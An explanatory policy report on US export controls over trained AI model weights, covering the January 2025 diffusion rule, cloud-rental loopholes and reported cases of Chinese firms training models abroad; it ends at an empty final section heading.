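# Export controls on trained model weights as a backstop to remote compute access

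## What is a weight control, and what gap is it meant to fill?

A weight control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending certain AI model weights to another country or to a foreign person. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as files and, together with the model's code, are enough to run it. The United States added a weight control to its export rules in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026.

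The idea of controlling weights grew out of controls on chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for building leading models. Because those restrictions applied to shipments, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in a third country, train a model there and send the weights back to China. One way to address this is to require a licence to export the weights. Another is to restrict the rental, which the government chose to do when it dropped the weight control.

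### Training a model and running it

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a law firm's summary of the January 2025 rule, describes weights as the numerical parameters that help determine what a model outputs for a given input. Before training, they are essentially random. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far the model's predictions fall from the words that come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words.

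Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the January 2025 rule, would take one Nvidia H100 about 8,000 years and a cluster of 25,000 nearly four months. The H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and these estimates assume that a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. The chips also have to work more or less as one machine, because they pool their corrections to the weights at every step before starting the next batch. This requires very fast connections, so a developer normally wants one large cluster rather than the same number of chips scattered over many small sites.

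Running the finished model is a much smaller job than training it. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is a file of about two terabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts the file to about 500 gigabytes with some loss of quality, and a single server with eight H100s has enough memory to hold that. Producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per weight, or around two trillion operations if the model uses every weight each time. With the same 10^26 operations that went into training, the owner could generate some 50 trillion tokens. Older or weaker chips can also run the model if they have enough combined memory, though it will answer more slowly.

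A service with millions of users still needs a great many chips to run a model, but the owner can add them gradually, mix different kinds and spread them over several sites, none of which is easy in training. The two-terabyte file can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. A company can therefore train a model on a large cluster of advanced chips in one country and run it in another.

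### How US export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. An "item" under these rules can be a physical commodity, software or technology. Technology here means certain kinds of information, such as a chip design.

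An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, this covers everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made items if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations. The foreign direct product rules add certain items made abroad using US technology, software or equipment. Published information and software are outside the regulations, with narrow exceptions.

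An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. To find out whether it needs one, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them, and 4E091 was the entry for model weights. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and can mostly be exported without a licence.

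BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* sets out the remaining steps. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter looks up each reason against the destination in a country chart, and an X in the box means the shipment needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. A shipment may also need a licence because of a restricted end use or end user, even if the chart shows no X. The rules on AI chips often refer to Country Group D:5, which consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and they usually add Macau.

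When someone does apply, the outcome depends a good deal on the licence review policy. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS can change the policy and leave the licence requirement in place, so readers can infer little from the existence of a control about how much is exported under it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

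The regulations also distinguish several kinds of movement. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". This covers a laboratory in California that uploads controlled weights to a server in London, and an employee who flies there with the weights on a hard drive. If the laboratory's London office then sends the file to Singapore, that is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as moving an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the office gives the file to a different company in London, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

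A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists exemptions for US permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses. The same release abroad, to someone from another foreign country, is a deemed reexport. These provisions don't cover object code, the compiled form of a program, so it matters whether the law treats weights as technology or as software. The January 2025 rule classed them as technology, so a laboratory could have needed a licence to give one of its own engineers access to them, though WilmerHale notes an exemption for permanent regular employees of companies based in a group of favoured countries.

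### Why renting a chip moved nothing

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys several thousand advanced chips and installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It rents them to a company in Shanghai through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies computing capacity and the customer runs its own software. Engineers in Shanghai log in remotely, upload their data and code, and start a training run. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the Malaysian company still owns them.

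BIS long held that renting out computing capacity was itself outside the export rules. In comments to the agency, the software industry association BSA (2023) quoted a BIS advisory opinion from January 2009. The opinion held that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. This was a fairly technical point about grid computing in 2009, but it became important once the restricted good was valuable almost entirely for the computing it could do.

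BIS acknowledged the problem in October 2023, when it revised its 2022 chip controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it responded to a commenter who had pointed out that Chinese users could move their workloads to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. The commenter added that even close US partners might provide the access unless they adopted matching controls. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" that China could use infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to undermine the controls, and that it was still evaluating a regulatory response. It asked the public what further rules it might need for customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models, and how a provider would recognise such a customer. In that question, BIS suggested possible thresholds based on a model's parameter count, training compute or training data, but it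 did not mention the export of the finished weights.

The same rule did require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips would be located elsewhere. BIS explained that it wanted to stop such companies from setting up cloud or data servers abroad to train their models. After October 2023, the Shanghai company therefore needed a licence to equip its own data centre in Malaysia with these chips, but it could still rent computing power from another company.

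Commentators disagreed about how much that remaining opening mattered. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the new headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese providers' own data centres abroad, and advised against controls on US companies that sell IaaS to Chinese customers. Later commentators were more concerned. In May 2025, after BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, read the 2023 statement as an admission that the chip rules did not reach IaaS, and concluded that the loophole appeared to be open again. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, described cloud access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies. They reasoned that rented computing had become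 powerful and plentiful enough to support the development of leading models, which weakens any control system built around goods that can be shipped. The government now takes this view too, and BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a way to keep companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

### The weight control as a backstop

In the Malaysian example, chips go to a data centre outside China. A Chinese company rents the compute, uses it to train a model, and transfers the resulting weights to China.

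Chip controls act on the first link, the sale of the chips, and they work badly here because the buyer is not Chinese and the United States generally wants to sell to it. A compute control, which legally restricts who may obtain or remotely use advanced chips, can act on the second link, the rental. A weight control acts on the last link by requiring a licence to send the trained weights to China, without restricting the sale or rental of the chips. It is called a backstop because it applies after the earlier controls have failed to prevent the training, or when they were never meant to prevent it.

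A weight control is attractive because months of work by thousands of chips end up in one set of files. If the trainer cannot lawfully take those files home, much of the reason for renting chips abroad may disappear. Cloud companies could still keep foreign customers whose models stay where they are or go somewhere harmless. But a control on this last step needs four things to work, and a chip control gets most of them with almost no extra effort.

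- Jurisdiction over weights made abroad. The Shanghai company's model has never been in the United States, and it is not of US origin merely because US-designed chips did the arithmetic. Unless it contains enough controlled US software or technology, only a foreign direct product rule can bring it under the EAR. The January 2025 rule had one, which rested on the chips used in the training.

- A definition of which weights count. Almost every piece of modern software with a machine-learning component has weights, down to the spam filter. A control has to pick out the few models that matter by some property that an exporter can establish before sending the file. It also has to cope with modified copies, and with models that anyone can already download.

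- A way to detect transfers. A server rack passes through freight companies and customs. Weights can leave a data centre as encrypted traffic on the same connection that carries everything else. The drafters of the January 2025 rule knew this. In the text that AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, a warning to cloud providers refers to a substantial risk that customers will export weights "due to their digital nature", and advises providers to inquire whether the customer intends to do so.

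- A transfer that matters to the user. The Shanghai company may not need the file in Shanghai. It can leave the weights on the Malaysian servers, run the model there and send questions and answers over the network, in which case nothing that a weight control covers ever reaches China. The control bites only if the company has some reason to hold the weights itself: to run the model on chips it already owns at home, say, or to use it on a closed military network, or to be safe from a foreign landlord who might one day cut off its access.

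## How do models trained abroad reach China?

Journalists have documented many deals in which Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad, but they have seldom been able to trace where the trained weights went. One newspaper account describes a company that trained a model in Malaysia and carried the weights back to China. In the other cases, the evidence covers only the rental, and reports that the weights returned to China are inferences, though often reasonable ones.

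### The hard drives in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, June 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips in total. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers loaded the data onto them to train a model.

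Some retellings got the amount of data wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took the 80 terabytes to be the contents of each drive and gave a total of 4.8 petabytes, sixty times the correct figure.

The company flew the data in because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Its engineers in China first spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the training program, since they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left the country.

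The company had already used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both businesses thought might attract less scrutiny. The company then registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The drives had travelled in one piece of luggage in 2024, but in 2025 the engineers split them among four suitcases to avoid arousing suspicion at Malaysian customs.

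None of this shows that the company broke a law. Huang and Lin note that several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is violating US rules. Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the story by checking for breaches of domestic law. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry said that Malaysian law did not class AI servers as controlled goods and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that evading export controls was illegal.

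AFP's summary mentions only a plan to bring the model back to China, but according to the original article, the engineers had already returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters, which are its weights. The reporters do not claim to have seen the files. They attribute the company's preparations to unnamed people involved in them. The one document they cite, a corporate registry entry, supports the account of the Malaysian entity but is not evidence about the weights. They do not name the company, the data centre or the model.

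The engineers brought back about one per cent or less of the data they had taken out, which would have fitted on one of their drives. At 16 bits per weight, 400 gigabytes could hold a model with 200 billion weights. The model may have been much smaller, because the files also included other results.

The model was probably not a leading one. Huang and Lin don't give the type of chip or the length of the training run, but the engineers left in early March and were back by mid-June. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400. If those were H100s, three months of training would come to a little under 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold in the January 2025 rule. Newer chips would raise the figure, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

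### Alibaba and ByteDance

Much larger companies also train abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The article, which also ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), cites two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said training abroad had increased steadily after April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Chinese company typically leases a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Reuters, in *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025), said it could not immediately verify the report.

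The Financial Times article names two families of models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, but it doesn't identify the versions that the companies trained abroad or mention weights returning to China. Tom's Hardware inferred in its summary of the article, *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, that the weights return to China and that the companies can then run them there on domestic chips.

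The inference that companies copy weights trained abroad into China is fairly strong, for two reasons. First, industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese companies increasingly use Chinese-made chips to answer users' requests. Doubao is the most popular AI app in China, with 324 million monthly users according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. ByteDance could in principle serve some of those users from abroad, but if it trained the model in Malaysia and runs it on chips in China, it must have moved a copy of the weights there.

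The second reason, according to the insiders in The Irish Times, is that China bars its technology companies from moving private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for local clients inside China. Customising a model on a client's data means training it a little further, which changes the weights. A company therefore has to either bring home the weights of a model it trained abroad or start from a model trained in China.

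Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the large Chinese data centre operator GDS Holdings, told Asia Times in early 2026 that Chinese companies cannot import the chips but can send their data abroad, train a model there and bring it back to China. He said they can do this because the US rules cover shipments of chips and not data or trained models.

Wojtaszek is well placed to know. He also sits on the board of DayOne, GDS's former international arm, which runs data centres in Singapore, Johor in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam. GDS still owns a quarter of DayOne, so both companies stand to gain from Chinese demand for computing abroad. He was describing what the rules allowed, though, and he named no customer, model or shipment. His remark makes it more believable that companies bring models home, but it doesn't show how often they do.

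### The cases reported in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe larger rentals, but none traces a model's weights from a rented cluster back to China. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in a cluster worth about $2.5 billion that Aolani Cloud would own and operate. *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the purpose as AI research and development outside mainland China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through an Indonesian company. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts this from a Wall Street Journal investigation.

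Kimi K3 comes closest to being a named example of a model trained abroad and brought into China. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the 2.8-trillion-weight model in July 2026 and claimed that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026).

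Press reports give other accounts of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. The Information, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reported that Moonshot used the data centres of two Chinese companies that had obtained Blackwells despite US and Chinese restrictions. Neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to link servers across data centres. Bloomberg reported, according to Asia Tech Review, that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplied, apparently in Thailand. People close to Moonshot told Bloomberg that these were H200s, an older type that Chinese companies can now buy in limited quantities. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but, according to The Next Web, did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement.

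Where Moonshot trained K3 determines whether the weights had to be moved to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot relies on H20s to run K3. If it trained the model in Thailand and those H20s are in China, it must have sent the weights to China to offer the service there. If it trained K3 in Chinese data centres, smugglers or middlemen had already brought the chips in, and the weights did not have to cross a border. Kratsios made the White House claim under his own name, but he wrote only "likely" and was making a political accusation. The press accounts rely on unnamed sources and conflict with one another. Moonshot has since published the weights, so their presence in China today is not evidence of where it trained the model.

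Other Chinese models probably involved no transfer of weights. In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were probably in Inner Mongolia, as Reuters reported in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If so, the chips went to China and the model was trained there, so there was no export of weights to control.

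The government has also focused on the chips. In July 2026 a BIS spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were gaining access to advanced US chips. After BIS restricted remote access in November, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said China had exploited such loopholes "for years" but gave no example of a model trained abroad that had reached China.

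### What nobody has counted

There is no public count of the models that Chinese companies have trained abroad, or of how many they brought back. It is also unclear whether companies usually bring back the full-precision weights, a compressed copy that is ready to run, or several versions saved during training. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia carried their weights home, but they had made the trip because of the 80 terabytes of data. A company that needs to move only the finished weights has much less reason to send anyone in person.

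The size of the training runs is just as uncertain. Reports often give the number of chips in a deal, but estimating a model's training compute also requires knowing how long the company used them to train it. Chinese companies also use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China. ByteDance might use its 36,000 chips to train one very large model or many small ones, or mostly to answer questions from TikTok users.

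Chips are easier to trace than model weights because they leave commercial records. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. All three routes it describes are for chips. When a company copies a file from a rented server to its own office, there is no sale and usually no customs declaration. The small number of documented cases of models being brought back to China is therefore weak evidence that it rarely happens.

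### Taking one's own weights home

These transfers are different from the theft of American AI, though people sometimes discuss the two together. The company in the Malaysian case supplied the data, prepared the training program and rented the servers. Under an ordinary rental contract, the resulting weights belong to that company, not to the owner of the servers. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems and copied Claude's weights would be taking another company's property, and could be prosecuted even if the file never left the United States.

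Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model to reproduce some of its abilities. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of leading US models in increasingly sophisticated ways. An organisation that does this trains its own weights and never obtains those of the US model, although it may have broken the US company's terms of use to get the training data.

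More than one of these complaints can apply to the same model. Quartz reported that Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted chips. Even if both accusations are true, Moonshot's own training run produced the K3 weights, so sending them from Thailand to Beijing would not have transferred a copy of Fable.

Enforcement is different when a developer downloads its own model than when someone steals another company's weights. An AI company has every reason to guard its weights against thieves, and it can call the police if it discovers a theft. When a Chinese developer downloads its own model from a rented server, nobody has lost anything. The data centre is returning a customer's files, and better security at American AI companies would not prevent the transfer. Without an export rule that covers the weights, the transfer is ordinary business.

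## How did the 2025 AI diffusion rule reach weights trained abroad?

Under the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a Chinese company would have needed a US licence to bring home certain models it had trained in a third country on servers rented from a local company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January and required companies to comply by 15 May, but BIS never enforced it. Most of its 41 pages are about chips. The provisions on weights extended US jurisdiction to models made abroad, required a licence to move them, and put pressure on the cloud companies whose customers train them.

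### A data centre as a factory

Weights trained in the United States are subject to the EAR from the start. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover weights trained elsewhere.

BIS already had such a rule for chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Even if neither the factory nor its owner is American, § 734.9(h) of the regulations can make such a chip subject to the EAR because the factory uses a major piece of equipment that is the direct product of US technology or software.

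The AI diffusion rule added § 734.9(l), which applied similar reasoning to weights by treating a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. A model trained abroad became subject to the EAR if it met two conditions. First, it had to fall under ECCN 4E091, which covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with some exclusions. Second, it had to come from a "plant" outside the United States, or from a "major component" of one, and that plant or component had to be subject to the EAR itself and on the control list as an advanced chip or a computer containing such chips. BIS explained that chips and servers would count as major components.

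A model could therefore come under US law through two foreign direct product rules in a row. BIS has jurisdiction over a chip made in Taiwan because it was made with US chip-making technology, and over weights trained in Malaysia because they were trained on that chip. If the chips are not subject to the EAR, § 734.9(l) doesn't apply to anything trained on them.

BIS strengthened the first of these links in the same rule. Until then, § 734.9(h) had mainly covered chips bound for certain groups of restricted countries, which did not include Malaysia. BIS replaced the list with the word "worldwide". Without that change, the owner of a cluster of Taiwanese-made chips near Kuala Lumpur might have argued that US law covered neither the chips nor the weights trained on them.

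The new section set no minimum for how much of the training had to happen on controlled chips. A developer who did nine-tenths of the training on uncontrolled chips and the rest on Nvidia's would have had to ask BIS whether the section covered the weights. BIS probably expected such cases to be rare. It believed nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology.

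The rule would still have covered a model after someone altered it. A note to the section included models that someone had trained further or modified, for example by fine-tuning (a shorter round of training, often on specialised data) or quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits). BIS added that the hardware used for this later work made no difference. A lab that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, then fine-tuned it on uncontrolled chips and quantised it to 4 bits, would still have had a model subject to the EAR.

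"Outside the United States" also includes China. As written, the rule would have required a lab that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia to get a US licence before giving the weights to another Chinese company, even if the weights never left China. The rule might also have covered weights trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to National Law Review, when BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, it also said it presumed the Ascend 910 series to be subject to the EAR. BIS had no obvious way to enforce either claim inside China. It had a better chance in countries like Malaysia, where data centres wanted to keep buying American chips.

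BIS based its claim to jurisdiction on the danger of the models. Developers build in safeguards against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but someone who holds the weights can remove them more easily. BIS argued that the risk was the same wherever a model was trained.

This argument works best when a malicious group gets hold of another developer's model, as in BIS's example of a terrorist organisation. It is weaker when a Chinese lab trains its own model, because the lab chooses its own safeguards and nobody has diverted the model. That case fits better with a broader aim BIS had for the rule, which was to reduce the risk that China and the other D:5 countries would obtain the most advanced models or the ability to develop them.

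### Who needed a licence

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of weights under ECCN 4E091, regardless of destination.

BIS gave a practical reason for requiring licences well beyond China. According to press reports, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. BIS thought the risk was even greater with weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere instantly. If every transfer needed a licence, BIS could examine the doubtful ones and attach conditions to the rest.

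BIS would presume denial of an application if the user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. BIS chose these partners because their governments took measures against diversion and it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. National Law Review pointed out that the list omitted many friendly countries, including Iceland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe, whose companies therefore faced the same presumption as Chinese ones.

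BIS defended the presumption of denial by arguing that a single mistake could let a group obtain the weights and have the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be difficult to stop.

Companies from the listed countries would rarely have needed to apply for a licence. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let exporters send them covered weights, including at their offices abroad, except those in Macau or a D:5 country, if the recipient met certain security standards. A French developer that trained a covered model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have sent the weights to a Japanese customer under the exception. It would have needed a licence to sell a copy to a Swiss bank, and its application would probably have been refused.

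The rule's drafting was untidy in places. For the review policy on foreign-made weights, § 734.9(l) refers to the paragraph on chips, but the policy is in § 742.6(b)(14). The preamble also describes that policy by destination, while the regulation applies it by headquarters. Weights sent to the Beijing office of a French company, for example, would face a presumption of denial under the preamble because they are going to China, but not under the regulation because the company is headquartered in France. For a Chinese lab sending weights to China, both lead to a presumption of denial.

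The exemption of permanent regular employees from the rules on deemed exports and reexports also depended on the employer's headquarters, which had to be in the United States or one of the 18 partners. The employee's nationality made no difference. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian laboratory could have worked with covered weights without a licence. On a literal reading, a Beijing lab would have needed a licence to give its own Chinese staff in Malaysia access to the weights they had just trained.

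### What the rule asked of cloud companies

A Chinese lab with no business in the United States might well ignore a US licence requirement for its own model weights. The data centre that rents it the chips has more to lose, since it will probably want to buy more chips. Much of the rule's practical effect would therefore have been on the data centre.

The AI diffusion rule added red flag 28 to BIS's list of warning signs that a company should look into before going ahead with a transaction. The flag applied when a provider of IaaS or other computing services was going to help train a model under ECCN 4E091 for a customer headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. BIS warned that if the customer then exported the weights without a required licence, the provider would have aided and abetted a violation. A provider that learned of plans to export the model had to apply for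 any required licence or tell the customer to do so.

The red flag that BIS added to the regulations covers anyone who provides the computing for training to any customer headquartered outside the listed countries. It is not limited to US providers or US subsidiaries. The preamble describes a narrower case, in which a provider in the United States trains a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company. Handing the finished weights to the subsidiary would be a domestic transaction, but the subsidiary might then pass them to its parent abroad. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, repeats this narrower description, under which the red flag would not have applied to a Malaysian provider.

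Lawyers also differed over how much the red flag required. WilmerHale took it as a sign that BIS believed it could hold providers liable under § 764.2(b) of the regulations. The firm called this a strict liability offence, which means BIS would not have to prove that the provider knew about the violation or intended it. The law firm Sheppard Mullin went further in its National Law Review commentary, saying that BIS had created a presumption that certain IaaS services would lead to an unauthorised export of the model, and so had in effect restricted cloud services to Chinese companies.

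Sheppard Mullin's description is stronger than the text, which refers to a "substantial risk" and directs the provider to ask questions. A provider could lawfully have trained a covered model for a Chinese customer who then left the weights where they were. In practice, though, the description was probably nearly accurate. If WilmerHale was right about strict liability, a provider could ask every question, receive a false answer and still be liable if the weights went to China. A licence would have settled the matter, but BIS applied a presumption of denial, so many providers would have turned the customer away.

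The same licence exception also let data-centre owners from the listed countries receive advanced chips without a licence. Each owner first had to certify in writing that it would not rent out those chips for training covered models to any company headquartered or located outside the listed countries, unless BIS gave permission. The restriction applies even to customers from India or Switzerland, although WilmerHale summarised it as a bar on customers from Macau and the D:5 countries.

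The supplier had to send the certification to BIS only if the owner was receiving chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million. TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold was equal to about 16,000 H100s.

The main way to get a large number of chips for data centres elsewhere was to become a "validated end user", a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive them without individual licences. Companies from the listed countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which would let them build in most of the world. Others, including Malaysian companies, could apply for authorisation in one country at a time.

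Validated end users and their parents and subsidiaries needed BIS's permission to train any part of a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries, or to train one at a site outside those countries, even for themselves. An American cloud company with this status would have needed permission to train its own leading model in Malaysia. The only general exception was for fine-tuning a covered model with up to 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

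The rule did not stop foreign customers from using a finished model remotely. The conditions for validated end users expressly allowed them to rent out computing for inference (running a trained model) and to offer access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive its answers. Under those conditions, BIS would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. BIS wanted to control where the weights and the largest clusters were while people around the world continued to use the models.

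Providers took on these restrictions when they bought new chips or obtained validated status. A Malaysian provider that had bought its chips before the rule and didn't apply for that status had made no such commitments. That left only the licence requirement for the weights and the warning in red flag 28, which applied however the provider had obtained its hardware. In this case the weight control would have worked as a backstop in the strict sense.

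### From Malaysia to Beijing

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a lab in Beijing wanted to rent Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company near Kuala Lumpur, train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 and send the weights home.

The Malaysian company would first have needed the chips. Its supplier could lawfully have shipped them in several ways, with different consequences for the lab. The table converts BIS's limits into numbers of H100s.

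| How the Malaysian company gets its chips | How many it can have | Can it train a covered model for the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| It owned them before the rule | All that it already has | Yes, but with the risk described in red flag 28 |
| Licence exception for small orders | About 1,700 a year | Yes, with the same risk, but one year's chips would need more than four years for the training |
| Individual licence | About 50,000 for all such buyers in Malaysia up to the end of 2027 | It depends on the conditions in the licence |
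| Validated end-user status | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Only with BIS's permission |

The cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance later planned to use in Malaysia shows how these limits would have worked. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cluster's total is roughly 1.3 billion. BIS planned to approve chips totaling only 790 million TPP for all of Malaysia by the end of 2027, not counting chips for validated end users. The cluster's owner would therefore have needed validated status, and even then it would have needed BIS's permission to train a covered model for ByteDance.

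When the lab then rents computing power, it needs no licence to log in and start a training run, because the rule did not treat remote access as an export. A provider with validated status must get BIS's permission before it trains the model. Any other provider must respond to red flag 28 by asking the lab where the weights will go.

Registering a local company to sign the contract, as the developer in the hard-drive case had done, would not have helped the lab much. With a large enough model, the red flag would have applied to that developer's Malaysian entity as well, because Malaysia was not on the list either. The provider would have had to ask about exports without first working out who was behind the customer. Who is behind the customer matters much more under the rule that BIS issued in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote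 Access* (2026), that rule's licence requirement for data centres depends on whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

When the training run ends, the weights are on the Malaysian servers and are subject to the EAR through § 734.9(l). Someone may need a licence even before the weights leave Malaysia. If the lab has Chinese engineers there, giving them access to the weights could be a deemed reexport to China, and the employee exemption does not cover a company headquartered in Beijing.

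The rule did not settle whether the provider needs a licence of its own. In its explanation of red flag 28, BIS describes the provider as transferring the finished weights to the customer. If that is also true of an ordinary rental in Malaysia, the provider is making an in-country transfer to a Chinese company and needs a licence. But an IaaS customer usually runs the training itself and controls the files throughout, so one could equally say that no transfer takes place.

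Sending the weights on to Beijing would be a reexport from Malaysia to China. The lab would need a licence whether it sent them over the internet or on a hard drive, even if it sent only a quantised copy. It could not use the exception for companies from the listed countries, because both its headquarters and the destination are in China. It would have to apply to BIS, which would probably refuse. The lab could avoid the requirement by publishing the weights for anyone to download, since the rule did not cover published models.

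If the lab sent the weights without a licence, it would violate the EAR, and the provider might be liable for aiding and abetting. The provider's best protection would be a record showing that it had asked about exports and told the lab to apply for a licence, although that might not be a complete defence under strict liability.

The lab could also leave the weights in Malaysia and use the model remotely from Beijing without a licence. The rule did not allow a Malaysian provider with validated status to store covered weights in its own data centre in Malaysia, but a provider without that status could have kept running the model for the lab.

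## Why was the weight control dropped, and what replaced it?

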